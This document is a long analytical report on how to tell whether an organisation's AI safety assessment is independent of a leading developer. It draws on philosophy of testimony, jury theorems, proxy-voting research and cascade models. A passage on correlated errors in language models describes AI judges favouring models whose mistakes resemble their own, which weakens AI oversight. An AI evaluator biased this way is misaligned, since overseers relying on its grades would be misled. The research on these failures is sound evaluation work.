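# How to judge whether a safety assessment is independent of a leading AI developer

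## Who follows whose safety positions, and why it matters

The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish the best-known views on how dangerous those models are and which precautions are enough. Many other organisations adopt these views. In this report, a leading developer is a company whose published safety positions others treat as the reference, and a follower is an organisation that adopts most of those positions, for whatever reason. Which company leads can differ from one issue to the next. Legislators, journalists and customers hear the same position from both and may become more confident in it, but whether they should depends on how the follower came to agree. Anyone can state a position, but far fewer organisations can make a safety assessment, which is a judgement about risk based on evidence the assessor has examined.

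A dispute in California shows how hard the difference is to see. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media, announced they were merging their rival ballot measures on chatbots and children. The merged measure required independent audits for child-safety risks but, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative* (2026), dropped the nonprofit's proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Other groups objected, and the sponsors sought legislation instead of a ballot vote. In March a new group, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, wrote to child-safety organisations asking them to endorse policy priorities including age verification and limits on advertising to children.

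Several of those organisations did not know who was behind the request. According to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, and its proposals closely resembled California legislation that OpenAI had backed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported that the company had pledged $10 million to the campaign. At least two groups withdrew once they found out, and Josh Golin, the head of FairPlay for Kids, declined to join. *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge* relays a statement in which coalition members and an OpenAI executive responded that they were fighting for the country's strongest law on children's safety and AI.

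A legislator reading the list of supporters would have taken each endorsement as a separate judgement by people who know about harm to children, and some may have been. The San Francisco Standard, which broke the story, described the priorities as "vague but fairly uncontroversial" (repeated in Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*), and a group that had wanted limits on advertising to children for years could easily sign. But endorsing a vague list is little evidence of whether the law OpenAI wanted would protect children well enough, which was the contested question. Groups that considered the ballot measure itself opposed it. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure on the grounds that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

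### What developers publish, and who checks it

Two kinds of document contain most of a developer's safety positions. The first is the safety framework, the developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and how it responds to the results. A typical framework names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and commits the company to tighter security and stronger safeguards, or to a halt, if a model reaches it. Frameworks differ a good deal in substance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives them median scores of only 16% to 21% on the four dimensions it covers.

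A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a particular model, describing the tests it ran and their results. It provides the evidence that the developer did what it promised in its framework. The developer writes both documents. Consumers and governments have to trust what the companies tell them, as The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* put it in January 2026.

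The usual answer to that problem is third-party evaluation, in which an outside organisation tests a developer's models or reviews its safety practices. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as leading examples. All three are small, and their field consists mostly of nonprofits and has yet to settle who should pay for the work. Demand for these evaluators rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that six companies that signed an accord with the Trump administration had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31. The law requires less than the accord. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, traces how legislators in California and New York put mandatory third-party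 evaluation into their bills and later removed it, while Illinois kept it.

### Three kinds of follower

The first group is smaller developers, whose customers rely on them to release models safely. A hospital that buys a system from a small AI company assumes that somebody has tested it in the form the hospital will use. A framework modelled on Anthropic's may be a good plan for that testing, but the developer still has to carry it out.

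Governments and other companies look to industry associations for statements of good practice. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) lists identifying safety best practices and sharing knowledge with policymakers among the forum's tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards organisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) says it would be modelled on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* adds that the three companies plan to proceed without government oversight. When an association endorses a practice that its largest members already follow, a reader needs to know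 whether anyone else had a say in the endorsement.

The public expects safety nonprofits to provide outside scrutiny. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's own framework. The model had reached the framework's "high" level for cybersecurity risk, and the group alleged that OpenAI had released it without the misalignment safeguards required at that level. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with an ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whichever interpretation is correct, the exchange revealed an ambiguity that a nonprofit would not have exposed by repeating OpenAI's conclusion.

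Not every small organisation follows a leading developer's safety positions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, publicly rejected a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the US government loosen antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez said that a few Silicon Valley companies should not be left in charge (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

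### Four explanations of agreement

Suppose a leading developer says its model gives a novice no meaningful help in making a biological weapon, and a smaller company that sells a product built on that model says the same. This could have happened in four ways.

The smaller company may have reached the same result independently, by hiring biologists and running its own tests. Something close to this happened in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because its own tests of them could not rule out misuse for biological weapons. The three companies have similar ideas of where the danger begins, though, so a flaw in those ideas could have misled them all.

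Or both companies may have drawn on a shared source, such as a law, template or study, with neither following the other. In late 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which commits them to allow some independent testing and to give early warnings (BetaKit, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). If Cohere and Anthropic now publish matching commitments on testing, the Paris text is enough to explain the match, whatever Gomez thinks of Anthropic's other proposals.

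In the third case, informed reliance, the smaller company uses the leading developer's assessment after checking that it applies and that its evidence is sound. A company can easily skip checking whether the assessment applies. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which models given extra training to write insecure code then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A company that has retrained a model therefore cannot assume that the original test results still hold.

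The remaining explanation is deference, in which the smaller company adopts a position because the leading developer holds it, without examining it. Clear examples are hard to document because few organisations admit to this. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and for outside evaluators with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly pledged to adopt the evaluator proposal, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Within days, the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described a consensus. The speed of this agreement is only weak evidence of deference, because these executives had warned of such risks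 for years and had all just seen the same series of alarming incidents.

The California endorsements don't fit neatly into this scheme. Groups that did not know of OpenAI's role cannot have been deferring to OpenAI. As far as they knew, they were signing a common template. But the template traced back to OpenAI, so anyone who explains agreement by a shared source still has to ask who wrote that source.

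### Why agreement alone proves nothing, and why following can be sensible

All four histories can end in the same published sentence. If the smaller company would have written that sentence whether or not the model was dangerous, reading it should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. But a close match with Anthropic or OpenAI does not prove deference, because people who check a sound position tend to agree with it.

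Following a leading developer's safety positions is often the best choice available to an organisation with ten staff, because the tests that matter are slow and expensive and even large developers struggle to interpret them. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its framework, wrote that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. The same results do not establish that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. An organisation with ten staff would not do better. AVERI, an institute founded in 2026 to promote independent audits, was seeking $13 million to cover a staff of 14, even though it does not build models.

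A small company that borrows thresholds and safeguards from a leading developer will probably end up with a better policy than it could have written alone. But counting that company as a second, independent assessor is a mistake.

Organizations that follow a developer's safety positions can also adopt its choice of which risks to study. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies' talk of existential risk was pushing aside existing dangers, such as the military use of AI. Whether or not she is right, a nonprofit that takes its list of risks from a leading developer may examine each one carefully and never ask what the list omits.

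### How common positions arose

Safety frameworks are the best-documented case of a position spreading through the industry. The evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with a draft later that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had done so by December 2025.

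Who followed whom is less clear than the dates suggest. Anthropic credits its own policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and wrote in an earlier version that it hoped the policy would be a prototype for other companies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also places Anthropic first and eleven companies after it. But the Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's draft and a METR primer together as the beginnings of the practice. If OpenAI was working from METR's idea, the two companies' policies are similar at least partly because they share a source, and OpenAI's coming second shows only that it took longer.

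The Seoul promise explains why the later companies published frameworks, but it explains less about what those frameworks contain. The March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked the nine newer policies for the components common to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It found many of them, though Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, and Cohere and Nvidia put more weight on risks specific to particular uses.

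The practice then became law in California, where S.B. 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have a similar core. CSIS found that the more demanding American bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. It also notes that Anthropic had published a proposal aimed at legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. A statute may therefore have shaped the framework a company publishes today, and the leading developers' existing practices may have shaped the statute. Statutes explain less about a ten-person company's framework, because California's requirement applies only to large developers.

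### The order of the checks

An outsider trying to work out which explanation is right can start with the facts that are easiest to establish. For an evaluator, these are who pays it, what access it has to the models, where its staff come from and whether it may publish its findings. For an association or advocacy group, the next question is who decides its positions. In the California case, checking that alone would have changed how a legislator read the list of supporters.

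The third check is to compare documents. It takes longer, and shared wording is easy to misread without knowing about the common templates and laws behind it. The fourth is to watch what an organisation does when the leading developer changes its position. This is potentially the most revealing check, because an organisation that follows at once without giving new evidence shows a sign of dependence that no single document could. It comes last because an outsider has to wait for a change or find one in the record.

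## What a second opinion adds when it follows the first

The checks are worth an outsider's time only if the way two organisations came to agree affects how much their agreement should count. We can use probability theory to calculate whether it does, but we need specific numbers, so we start with an example.

Suppose one in ten new models poses a serious hazard, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon. A leading developer announces that its new model is safe because it passed the developer's tests. Those tests pass about 90% of harmless models and about 20% of hazardous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 810 of the 900 harmless ones and 20 of the 100 hazardous ones would pass. Only 20 of the 830 models that pass are hazardous, so the announcement lowers the chance of a hazard from 10% to 2.4%.

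A smaller company now says that the same model is safe. If it runs its own tests, which are as accurate as the leading developer's and make unrelated errors, it passes 4 of those 20 hazardous models and 729 of the 810 harmless ones. The chance that the model is hazardous then drops to 4 in 733, or 0.55%. If the company just repeats whatever the leading developer announces, it passes all 830, and the chance stays at 2.4%.

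Many followers presumably copy some of the leading developer's verdicts and run their own tests for the rest. If a company copies 80% of the time, at random, it passes 84% of the hazardous models that got past the leading developer and 98% of the harmless ones. Its agreement therefore lowers the chance that a model is hazardous to about 2.1%. Ten such companies would all have to agree to provide as much evidence as one independent assessor.

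A reader who discounts this company's agreement with the leading developer has no reason to discount its disagreement. The company disagrees only when it has run its own tests, so if it announces a hazard, the chance of a hazard rises from 2.4% to 16.5%, exactly as it would if the company never copied anyone.

### Goldman's argument

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman argues that counting the other experts on each side doesn't help if they simply adopt the view of the expert they follow. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and so are exactly as reliable. Counting the followers gives a listener no further reason to believe the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds nothing if all four passed it on uncritically.

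The proof uses Bayes' rule, on which a piece of evidence supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. Take a listener who already knows that the leader believes some claim H. The follower's belief gives the listener more support for H only if

P(follower believes H | leader believes H, H true) > P(follower believes H | leader believes H, H false).

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the follower's agreement adds nothing. A follower who goes along with the leader only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same whether the leader is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". The company that copied 80% of the time does discriminate, but only because of the tests it ran the rest of the time. If it had tossed a coin instead of running those tests, it would have passed 90% of the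 hazardous models and 90% of the harmless ones, so its agreement would have added nothing.

Goldman describes two ways a second opinion can carry some weight. Its holder can reach it without relying on the leader, for instance by running a separate experiment. Or the holder can listen to the leader's reasons, look for possible flaws the leader never considered, and agree only after finding that none holds up. This second way, informed reliance, counts because the follower might have caught a mistake.

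The number of experts who agree can still matter. Goldman allows that a layperson may often presume some independence among scientists, because they habitually criticise one another. Another philosopher, John Pollock, suggested to Goldman that when nothing is known about whether experts are independent, a listener may assume they are until some evidence points the other way. Goldman rejected this because people in one field so often take their views from the same third party. Frontier AI safety is a small field with a few prominent companies at its centre, so Goldman's default of not assuming independence seems safer there.

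### Coady's and Lackey's replies

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He argued that the formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. He also offered a qualified defence of siding with the greater number of experts. Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that nobody has defined a kind of dependence that makes a second opinion worthless.

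Zach Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out Lackey's argument with a story about a logic exam. Anna gives one answer to a question, and Beth and Chad give the opposite one, but Chad copied from Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's answer counts depends on how Chad copied. If Chad looked over Beth's working first, or at least made sure that Beth was good at logic, Chad's agreement is a reason to trust Beth's answer a little more. If Chad copied without thinking, the answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrationality. On this view, there is no need for a separate rule about dependence.

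Barnett accepts much of this but gives a counterexample. In it, millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by the way it struts, and one person judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. The millions say the chicken is male, and the one says it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, although nobody copied and nobody was irrational. Similarly, if five developers ran the same biology test on the same model and all reported that the model passed, their reports would share a source, and all five would miss any hazard the test misses.

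Barnett proposes asking how confidently an observer could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If the observer could have been certain, the second opinion adds nothing. This also applies when Chad checks Beth's general ability and then copies her answer. The check is evidence in Beth's favour, but an observer who already knows that Beth passed it learns nothing more from the copied answer. Similarly, a smaller developer might review a leading developer's testing methods once, approve of them, and then adopt a dozen of its conclusions. The review has some value, but the matching conclusions add nothing to it unless the smaller developer examined them too.

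In the opening example, suppose the smaller company runs no tests but reviews the leading developer's evidence, catches half of the developer's mistaken "safe" verdicts and never raises a false alarm. It would then approve 10 of the 20 hazardous models and all 810 harmless ones. An approved model would have a 1.2% chance of being hazardous, compared with 2.4% if the company had copied the developer's verdicts and 0.55% if it had run fresh tests. Lackey and Goldman would both give weight to this company's approval, but not to the approval of a company that had read nothing. In practice they disagree less than their exchange suggests, because both accounts depend on whether the follower could have found a mistake.

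Even organisations that do their own tests can add nothing if they announce their verdicts one after another. Economists call this an information cascade, an idea that Coady brings into the dispute. Suppose each organisation tests the model, takes account of earlier announcements, and says "safe" if it then puts the chance of a hazard below 5%. The first two say "safe", which lowers the estimated chance to 0.55%. The third gets an alarming test result, but this raises its estimate only to 4.2%, so it also says "safe". The fourth can tell that the third would have said "safe" whatever its test showed, so it learns nothing from that announcement and is in the same position as the third was. Every organisation after the second has done real work and reasoned correctly, yet its announcement carries no information. An outsider would learn about the alarming result only if the third organisation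 published its test results along with its verdict.

### Large groups and the jury theorem

The usual reason for trusting a large group is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose people vote on a question with two possible answers, and each is more likely than not to be right, independently of the others. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty. If three voters are each right two-thirds of the time, all three are right in 8 cases out of 27 and exactly two are right in another 12, so the majority is right in 20 cases out of 27, or 74%, compared with 67% for a single voter. A very large group can be reliable even if each member is only slightly better than chance. With 10,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time.

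The multiplication in that proof is valid only if the chance that one voter is right does not depend on whether another is right. Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, showed that voters who influence one another and listen to the same leaders can still meet this condition, because two people can both take guidance from one leader and still make their mistakes on different occasions. Many theorists, including John Rawls, had concluded that such influence prevented the theorem from applying to real voters.

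Estlund proves with a constructed case that voters can defer to an opinion leader and still be statistically independent of each other. The leader is right 80% of the time. Two voters each agree with the leader 60% of the time, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right in 36% of cases, which is 0.6 × 0.6, as independence requires. For comparison, two voters who ignore the leader are each right only 55% of the time. Deference has made the voters more accurate without correlating their errors, so a majority of many such voters would be more accurate too.

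Followers must still choose well when to disagree with the leader. Estlund imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten, confident of knowing when the paper is wrong. If this confidence is misplaced, the three departures are effectively random. Suppose the paper is right 70% of the time. A follower who disagrees at random is then right 58% of the time, whereas Estlund's condition for independence requires at least 70%. The follower has to make up the 12-point difference through judgement, for instance by knowing which subjects the paper tends to get wrong. Estlund leaves open how often real voters manage this. The argument preserves the followers' independence from one another, but they still depend on the leader.

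Cato and Inoue (2022) reach a less optimistic result in *Are good leaders truly good?* In their model, voters know how reliable their leader is. If the leader is more reliable than each voter's private evidence, a rational voter follows the leader every time. The majority is then right exactly as often as the leader, no matter how many people vote.

Much weaker deference can have nearly the same effect. Cato and Inoue consider voters who are right 55% of the time on their own but follow a leader 20% of the time. The leader is right 80% of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter has only a 44% chance of being right (0.8 × 0.55), so the majority of a large crowd will almost always be wrong too. This makes the crowd about as reliable as the leader. If the leader were right only 60% of the time and voters followed 5% of the time, a large enough crowd would almost always be right. In this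 model, a large crowd loses this advantage once voters follow the leader more than about 9% of the time. Applied to AI safety, the model suggests that the better a leading developer's reputation, the less its followers' agreement adds, because a good reputation makes following more attractive.

Additional opinions can still help when they are not fully independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more modest jury theorem, in which large groups do better than small ones but are still fallible.

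### The effective number of assessors

A formula from survey statistics turns these ideas into a single figure:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of organisations that have given a verdict, and ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. It is 0 if one organisation's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 if they always err together. The result, n_eff, is the effective number of assessors, meaning the number of fully independent assessors that would provide as much information as the group.

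| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Five organisations | Twenty organisations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.39 | about 1.95 | about 2.4 | about 2.6 |
| 0.8 | about 1.2 | about 1.2 | 1.25 |

Adding organisations cannot raise the effective number of assessors above 1/ρ while the correlation, ρ, stays the same. The company that copied 80% of the time fits the bottom row. Its errors correlate at about 0.8 with the leading developer's, so the two together count as roughly 1.1 assessors.

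The formula uses the correlation between assessors' errors, which can be low even when two organisations nearly always agree, because good assessors agree whenever both are right. Barnett points out that two assessors who are each right five times out of six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have no contact. The formula also assumes that every pair is about equally correlated, which is untrue when several assessors follow one leader. It treats all errors alike, although in a safety assessment a hazard that everyone misses does far more harm than a shared false alarm.

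### Measurements on AI models

No one has published a value of ρ for organisations that assess AI safety. Researchers have measured it for AI models, because developers now routinely use models to grade other models' output, often in panels that vote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The task was to classify the first sentence as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent models. Groups of five averaged 1.96, so the last four models added very little.

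The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine models with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. Unanimity was also a poor guarantee of accuracy. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent errors would have made that rate roughly 0.02%.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Two models from one developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. The effective number was between 2 and 2.5 on two other sets of language questions and on a task in which the models picked the better of two chatbot answers.

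Kohli reports that human panels did about twice as well, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8, but this comparison is much weaker than the rest of the study. Kohli drew ten labels for each pair from the pool of a hundred without tracking individual annotators, as if they were interchangeable. That procedure cannot detect groups of people who tend to make the same mistakes or who influence each other. The pool's majority also defined the correct answer, so an error most annotators shared would count as correct. Real human panels may well be less independent than these figures suggest.

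Two studies from 2025 found the same pattern across many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs.

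Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that removes the agreement two models would show because both are accurate. They grouped 130 models by ability and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. The researchers also had nine models mark written answers without access to the correct solutions. Each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a more capable Llama model as 67% correct. These results are a warning to any organisation that uses a leading developer's model as its own evaluator. The study establishes a correlation but does not identify its cause, and it measured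 similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

### What does not carry over to organisations

The arithmetic applies to any group of assessors, as does the warning that assessors from different companies may still think alike. But the measured value of 0.39 is not an estimate for AI companies or nonprofits. Kohli could calculate it because there were 1,000 questions, each with an agreed answer. Organisations issue far fewer safety verdicts, on questions that are hard to compare, and it may take years to learn which verdicts were wrong. Some errors may never be discovered, because a hazardous model that nobody misuses looks the same as a safe one.

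The sources of correlation also differ between models and organisations. Kohli's nine models answered without seeing each other's votes, so their errors matched for other reasons, probably including similar training. Organisations read one another's reports, recruit from one another and sometimes share funders, and they know what the leading developer has announced before they give their own view. Each of these could make their errors more correlated than any in the model studies.

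Unlike a model answering a fixed question, an organisation can reject the question, ask for more data or design a test that nobody has tried. Also, nobody has to settle a safety question by majority vote. If one group shows that a model's safeguards fail, and the demonstration holds up, it does not matter that nine others found no problem.

Organisations can also deliberately develop different strengths. *Value of independence between experts* argues that experts with a wider range of critical viewpoints are less likely to accept a mistaken hypothesis together. Barnett shows that agreement between such experts can be worth more than agreement between fully independent ones. Two assessors will rarely settle on the same wrong answer if their skills are complementary, with at least one of them strong on every question. If a group of biologists and a group of security engineers each examine all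 the evidence on a model and conclude that it is safe, their agreement may therefore be worth more than that of two equally reliable groups of biologists.

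## How an organisation loses the ability to assess for itself

Biologists and security engineers can correct each other's mistakes only while somebody keeps paying both. A hypothetical company of thirty people, for example, might sell clinics a chatbot built on a leading developer's model. To test it for dangerous medical advice, the company would have to employ a clinician and an engineer and write several hundred test conversations. Most of that cost is the same whether the company releases one product a year or ten. A leading developer can spread the cost over many products, but the small company can save nearly all of it by adopting the leading developer's position instead of running its own tests. It may lose nothing in the first year, because the position was probably sound when the company adopted it.

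With no tests to run, the company has no reason to hire the clinician, and a clinician already on the staff will probably leave for a job with more to do. The test conversations then go out of date because nobody adds the failures that customers report, and nobody revises the list of threats. By the third year the company has retrained the chatbot twice and started selling it directly to patients, and the leading developer's assessment covered neither change. Someone who understood the original tests would notice this quickly, but nobody like that works there any more, so the company goes on repeating the position in good faith.

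Nobody seems to have followed a real AI company through all these steps. On the last step, *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they were running for accuracy, drift and misuse. Among small firms the figure was 9%. Many of those firms may never have been able to assess their systems, so the survey is weak evidence that organisations lose this ability. Shareholder voting offers better evidence on why organisations stop doing their own research, because researchers can compare millions of votes with the advice the voters received.

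### When good advice leaves a group worse informed

A large investor owns shares in thousands of companies and votes on proposals at their meetings. Many investors pay a firm called a proxy adviser to study the proposals and recommend how to vote. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have more than 90% of the market.

Malenko and Malenko (2019), in *Proxy Advisory Firms*, ask whether a proxy adviser improves the outcome of a shareholder vote. In their model, a proposal is equally likely to raise or lower a company's value. Each shareholder can pay for research, buy the adviser's recommendation, or vote with neither. The adviser is honest and sets its own price.

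A shareholder's vote changes the result only if the other votes split evenly, so each shareholder has little reason to spend much on information. Each compares the accuracy and price of an adviser's recommendation with those of their own research, and ignores how many others have bought the same recommendation. That number matters a lot to the group, because everyone who follows the adviser is wrong on the same occasions, while the mistakes of shareholders who do separate research tend to cancel out.

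A draft by Malenko and Malenko (2016) includes an example in which 35 shareholders vote on a proposal. Each can do research that is right 65% of the time and costs 1.5% of what the proposal could be worth to them. Without an adviser, each shareholder does research with a probability of 44.5%, and the draft's formulas imply that the majority is right about 79% of the time. If an adviser who is right 75% of the time sells a recommendation, the most profitable price is about 1.6%, slightly more than research costs. At that price, no shareholder does research, only about a fifth buy the recommendation, and the rest vote without information. The majority is then right only about 70% of the time, although the adviser is more accurate than any single shareholder.

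In this example, the adviser improves decisions only if its recommendations are right more than about 92% of the time. If research cost half as much, even a perfect adviser would not improve decisions, because it would still charge too much for most shareholders to buy its recommendations. But an adviser always helps if nobody would have done any research without it.

Leading AI developers publish their safety frameworks free of charge, which changes the result. If the adviser's recommendation were free, all 35 shareholders would follow it, and the group would be right as often as the adviser. In this example that is 75% of the time, still below the 79% the shareholders achieved alone, but any adviser more accurate than 79% would now improve the vote. A free framework therefore probably helps where small companies would otherwise have tested nothing, and is more likely to do harm where it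 replaces the work of companies that could have tested well.

The model covers a single vote, and a shareholder who skips research for that vote can buy it for the next one at the same price. An organisation that has let its specialists go has to recruit and train new ones before it can assess for itself again, so its loss of ability should be harder to reverse than the model implies.

### How many funds vote automatically

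Some funds have almost entirely stopped deciding for themselves how to vote, a practice known as robo-voting. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, by Matsusaka and Shu, examined more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast between 2008 and 2021. It counted a fund family (all the funds under one manager) as a robo-voter if at least 99% of its votes in a year matched one source's recommendations. In 2021 a third of families met this definition. Of all families, 22% followed ISS, 4% followed Glass Lewis, and 6% followed the management of the companies they owned. With a cutoff of 99.9%, the total was 20%.

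Most of these families were small. In recent years they cast only about 2% of votes, and they could have changed the result in fewer than 2% of elections. Those figures exclude pension funds and funds that study a few issues and delegate the rest. For AI safety, the share of organisations may matter more than the share of votes, because a nonprofit with ten staff takes up the same space on a list of endorsements as one with five hundred.

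Cost largely explains which funds follow ISS's recommendations. Iliev and Lowry (2013), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, ranked funds by six characteristics that affect whether research is worth paying for, such as a fund's size and how long it keeps its shares. On contentious votes about executive pay, the funds with the least to gain from research followed ISS 86% of the time, while those with the most to gain followed it 15% of the time. On contentious governance votes, the figures were 77% and 19%. Active voters disagreed with ISS most on issues where it gave nearly every company the same recommendation. On those issues, a fund that follows ISS most needs someone who can tell whether a general rule suits a particular company.

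Automatic voting would do little harm if the advice were reliably good. Matsusaka and Shu (2022) found that between 2004 and 2017 advice from Glass Lewis generally moved funds towards the votes they would have cast if well informed, while advice from ISS more often moved them away. They also found suggestive evidence that ISS had slanted its recommendations under pressure from socially responsible investors, who wanted to influence the funds that voted automatically. If that is right, interest groups have a reason to lobby an adviser when many funds follow its advice automatically.

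A fund that departs from a proxy adviser's standard advice may not have done any research of its own. *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (Hu, Malenko and Zytnick, 2026) uses data from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis on 25,046 funds at 333 institutions from 2011 to 2017. About 80% of the funds received custom recommendations, which Glass Lewis produced by applying rules the client had chosen in advance. Its voting platform fills in each ballot and, for most funds, submits it automatically unless the fund steps in. On automatic ballots, funds with custom rules departed from the standard advice about a quarter of the time, compared with about 5% for other funds. Across the whole sample, funds submitted 36% of ballots by hand.

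Custom rules may also have freed some time for harder decisions, since funds that used them concentrated their manual votes on contentious meetings more than other funds did. A small AI developer could likewise adapt a leading developer's framework once and save its staff's time for the risks specific to its own product. But if it then never examined a model, it would be no better at assessing risk than a company that had copied the framework word for word, even though its policy would look different from the original.

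An organisation with enough money can start doing its own assessments again. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both proxy advisers with an internal AI system, according to Fortune (2026). Few of the organisations that follow a leading AI developer could afford to do the same.

### Decisions made one after another

An organisation can stop using its own evidence even when nobody is selling it advice, as in an information cascade. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out how often a cascade leads a group to the wrong answer.

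Suppose a new safeguard is as likely to work as to fail, and developers decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each runs a test that is right 75% of the time. Each can see earlier developers' decisions but not their test results.

1. The first developer's test is favourable, so it adopts the safeguard.
2. The second developer's test is favourable too, and it also adopts. Had the test been unfavourable, the evidence would have been evenly balanced and the developer would have tossed a coin.
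3. The third developer's test is unfavourable. Two adoptions outweigh one bad result, so it adopts anyway. The cascade has begun, and everyone after it adopts too.

If the safeguard works, the first two developers start a correct cascade 65.6% of the time and a mistaken one 15.6% of the time. In the remaining 18.8% of cases they make opposite choices, which leaves the third developer in the same position as the first. Developers eventually settle on the right answer in 81% of sequences and the wrong one in 19%, however many join. If 21 developers had published their test results and followed the majority, they would have been right more than 99% of the time.

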